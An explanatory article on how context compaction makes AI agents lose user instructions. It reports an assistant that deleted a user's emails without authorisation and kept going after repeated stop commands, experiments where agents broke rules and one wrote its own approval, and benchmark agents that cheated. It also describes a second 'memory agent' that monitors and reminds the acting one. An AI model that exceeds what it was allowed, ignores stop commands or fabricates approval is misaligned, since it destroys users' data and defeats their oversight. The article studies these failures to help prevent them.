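In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked the open-source assistant OpenClaw to go through an inbox and suggest what to delete. The blogger Simon Willison quotes the rest of the instruction: "don't action until I tell you to". The instruction had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that the harness replaced the history with a summary, a step called *compaction*, and the agent began deleting emails. Yue wrote that the instruction was lost during compaction.

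Yue was less sure about the full explanation. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed something. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records that the agent also carried on after repeated commands to stop. Those commands were new, so the loss of an old instruction can't explain why the agent ignored them.

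In the second case, the developer knows exactly what the agent lost. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic changed its coding agent, Claude Code, to clear the model's older reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, Claude Code kept clearing the reasoning at every later turn, which made the model "seem forgetful and repetitive" until Anthropic fixed it on April 10. InfoQ (2026) adds that the model kept working with less and less memory of why it had chosen its approach. Other changes Anthropic made that spring also affected quality, so users' complaints don't isolate the effect of this one.

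### The same task with the instruction restored

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, rebuilt the inbox incident as an experiment. They gave the open model GPT-OSS-120B a mailbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness replaced it with a summary. The researchers produced 20 such summaries and continued from each one five times, with messages such as "Keep going" that never authorised a deletion:

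| Stage | Sessions with an unauthorised deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the instruction repeated | 13 of 100 |

The summary kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the instruction (37%). These figures are less certain than they look, because the 100 sessions share 20 summaries, and only five of those kept the instruction.

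In the last row, the latest message repeated the instruction, which provides a comparison missing from failure records. The agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one, the agent itself wrote something like the user's approval, and in another it asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool. Repeating the instruction removed a little over half of the violations, and forgetting can't explain the rest.

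Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, ran a shorter test in which seven models each received a rule, such as never sending email outside the company, and later a request that would break it. With the full history in view, no model broke a rule in 189 trials. After compaction replaced the history with a summary, models broke the rule in 30% of trials. The rate returned to zero when the harness put the rule back after compaction. In one check with GLM-5.1, Chen changed only whether the summary contained the rule. The model broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary left it out, and never when the summary included it.

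A visible rule was enough for Chen's agents but not for the inbox agent, perhaps because Chen's agents had to make a single decision after a fairly short history, while the inbox agent had to follow its instruction through many more steps. Chen also kept the summaries very short. When the limit rose from 15 words to 300, violations fell from 28% to 7%.

### What coding agents' summaries leave out

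*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) followed stronger models through repeated compactions. One of its benchmarks, ProgramBench, asks an agent to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules: no copying, no internet access and no wrapping of the original. Although the summary prompt asks the model to keep constraints, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules on average, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary builds on the one before, so a dropped rule seldom comes back. Models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 leaving out 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73.

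Benchmark scores hardly reflected these losses. For the two models with the largest context windows, compacting early or late made no measurable difference to performance. Losing the rules didn't cause the cheating, because the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction.

Salle and colleagues also looked at 44 real coding sessions. A language model extracted 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction, and another judged whether the next summary kept them. Overall, 19% were missing, or 24.5% according to a judge from a different model family. Summaries left out only 6.2% of instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what not to do or touch. An agent can see a half-built feature in its files, but it can't see which files the user wanted left alone. Salle and colleagues did not measure whether the agents then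 broke the missing instructions.

A simple remedy is to store users' instructions separately rather than rely on the summariser to keep them. In Wang and colleagues' version, a small model reads each user message and copies any lasting instruction into a list, which the harness adds to every summary. The list kept over 90% of the instructions planted in long histories, while the compaction methods tested kept 17% on average. In two-choice questions about what to do next, the share of compliant answers rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. But the list holds only what users said, not what the agent discovered or which of its attempts failed, and it may not help an agent that overlooks an instruction already in its context.

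### Behavioral state decay

*Remember When It Matters*, a July 2026 paper by researchers at Meta, calls this wider problem *behavioral state decay*. The term means that information which should guide an agent's next action no longer does, whether or not it is still in the context. For example, an agent notes a requirement early and breaks it while fixing an unrelated bug, or sees a command fail and later tries a nearly identical one. The definition covers lost summaries as well as the controlled tests in which models could state a user's preference but didn't act on it.

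Recall on request, as in SAM, does little for an agent that doesn't realise it should search. Suppose an airline's agent has read that customers can't modify basic-economy tickets, and 30 messages later a customer asks it to modify one. The agent could look the rule up, but if it doesn't remember that there might be one, it will treat the request as routine and go ahead without searching.

One of Salle and colleagues' tests offers indirect evidence on this. Before each compaction, the harness saved the full history to a file and included the file's location in the summary. This did not improve scores on any of the three benchmarks, and on one it lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score from 0.38 to about 0.24. The agents may have had little to gain from the file, since their scores depended little on what the summaries left out.

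### A second model that reminds the first

Meta's researchers leave the acting agent as it is and run a second model, the memory agent, beside it. The memory agent can run at any fixed interval, and in the main experiments it ran at every step. It sees the task description, the last eight messages and a memory bank that it maintains itself. The bank has three parts:

| Part of the bank | Contents | Can the acting agent see it? |
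|---|---|---|
| Status | Progress, open issues and risks | Never |
| Knowledge | Requirements, file paths, verified facts | Only through reminders |
| Procedures | Attempts, their results and diagnoses | Only through reminders |

At each step the memory agent first edits the bank. It can update the status, add an entry to either of the other parts, or delete an outdated entry. It then writes a short reminder or writes nothing. The harness adds the reminder to the acting agent's next call only, so old reminders don't pile up in the context. The memory agent's instructions discourage general advice and tell it to write a reminder only when something in the bank is likely to affect the next decision.

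In one airline case, a customer claimed to have Gold status, but a look-up showed an ordinary membership. Without the memory agent, the acting agent paid compensation based on the claim. When the memory agent was present, it reminded the acting agent to rely on verified records. In a programming task, the memory agent noticed that several attempts to edit a file had failed and pointed out a workaround.

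The researchers tested the method on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and on τ²-Bench (tau-squared-Bench), in which an agent serves simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. Claude Opus 4.6 was the memory agent throughout:

| Benchmark | Acting model | Alone | With memory agent | Extra tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (85 tasks) | Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6% | 45.9% | 7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (85 tasks) | Opus 4.6 | 43.5% | 45.9% | 2 |
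| τ²-Bench (278 tasks) | Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0% | 61.8% | 19 |
| τ²-Bench (278 tasks) | Opus 4.6 | 66.2% | 68.7% | 7 |

Some of these differences could be chance. *How Much Should an Agent Remember* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) ran identical agents twice on another benchmark and found that about 32 of 168 tasks changed from pass to fail or the reverse. If the same share of tasks changed here, independently and in either direction, two identical runs would typically differ by about $\sqrt{16} = 4$ tasks on Terminal-Bench and $\sqrt{53} \approx 7$ on τ²-Bench. By that standard, Sonnet's gain of 19 tasks is probably real, its gain of 7 is suggestive, and neither of Opus's gains can be distinguished from chance.

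### The memory or the onlooker

Sonnet 4.5 had a stronger model watching it at every step, and that alone might have helped. To see which parts of the system mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time on τ²-Bench, with Sonnet 4.5 still acting. The numbers of tasks passed, worked out from the reported percentages, are as follows:

| Help given to Sonnet 4.5 | Airline (of 50) | Retail (of 114) | Telecom (of 114) | All (of 278) |
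|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 56 | 63 | 153 |
| Bank, with reminders when needed | 39 | 65 | 66 | 170 |
| Bank, with a reminder at every step | 36 | 67 | 68 | 171 |
| Whole bank visible, no reminders | 37 | 60 | 66 | 163 |
| Advice from a second model, no bank | 31 | 62 | 76 | 169 |
| Mem0, retrieving stored facts | 34 | 68 | 67 | 169 |

(The full system passed two more tasks in the main results than it did here.)

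Adding a strong second model to watch Sonnet, with no memory bank, led to 16 extra completed tasks, compared with 17 for the full system. The bank therefore added almost nothing to the overall average. But Mem0 did equally well by retrieving stored facts, without a second model to judge when Sonnet needed them. Either kind of help seems to be enough for the average gain, and we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributes when they are combined.

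The option of staying silent made no visible difference, since Sonnet passed one more task with constant reminders than with selective ones. When shown the whole bank, it passed seven fewer tasks than with selective reminders, which is about as large a difference as chance typically produces.

The researchers prefer an average that gives each of the three domains equal weight. By that measure, the full system scores highest at 64.3%, compared with 63.5% for constant reminders, 62.1% for Mem0 and 61.0% for advice without a bank. Its lead over advice without a bank comes mainly from the 50 airline tasks, where it passed eight more. In telecom, advice without a bank passed ten more tasks than the full system. Airline tasks often depend on a policy clause or a fact from much earlier in the conversation, as in the Gold status case, so the bank may well matter more there. The researchers would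 need to repeat the runs to confirm this.

When Opus 4.6 watches another Opus, the gains shrink to 2.4 and 2.5 points. This may be because much of Sonnet's gain came from Opus being the stronger model, or because Opus forgets less and needs fewer reminders. It may also be simpler to let Opus do the work, since the memory agent already calls it at every step. On τ²-Bench, Opus alone scored 66.2%, more than Sonnet with Opus watching (61.8%), though on Terminal-Bench the pair completed two more tasks than Opus alone.

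A model that monitors an agent also needs to know what the agent is supposed to do. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginnings of Terminal-Bench runs and judge whether each could still succeed. Among the runs that could no longer succeed because of an ignored requirement, it identified 3% when it knew only the task's name and 22% when it had the requirements. Meta's memory agent receives the task description at every step, so it can notice many broken requirements without remembering anything. A simpler test would be to repeat the requirements to the acting agent at every step, without a second model. The researchers didn't include that comparison, although a single repetition prevented more than half of the unauthorised deletions in the inbox experiment.

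The best evidence that the memory agent doesn't have to be stronger than the model it assists comes from a smaller pair of models. Qwen3.5-27B served as the memory agent for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a larger model from the same family, on terminal tasks. Without training, the memory agent slightly lowered the average reward, from 0.709 to 0.693. Training it on examples from a prompted memory agent raised the reward to 0.720, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.734. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which was not used in training, the trained memory agent raised the larger model's score from 37.6% to 41.1%, a gain of three tasks out of 85, which is too few to rule out chance. The training may have taught the small model when a reminder is useful, or more about terminal work in general.
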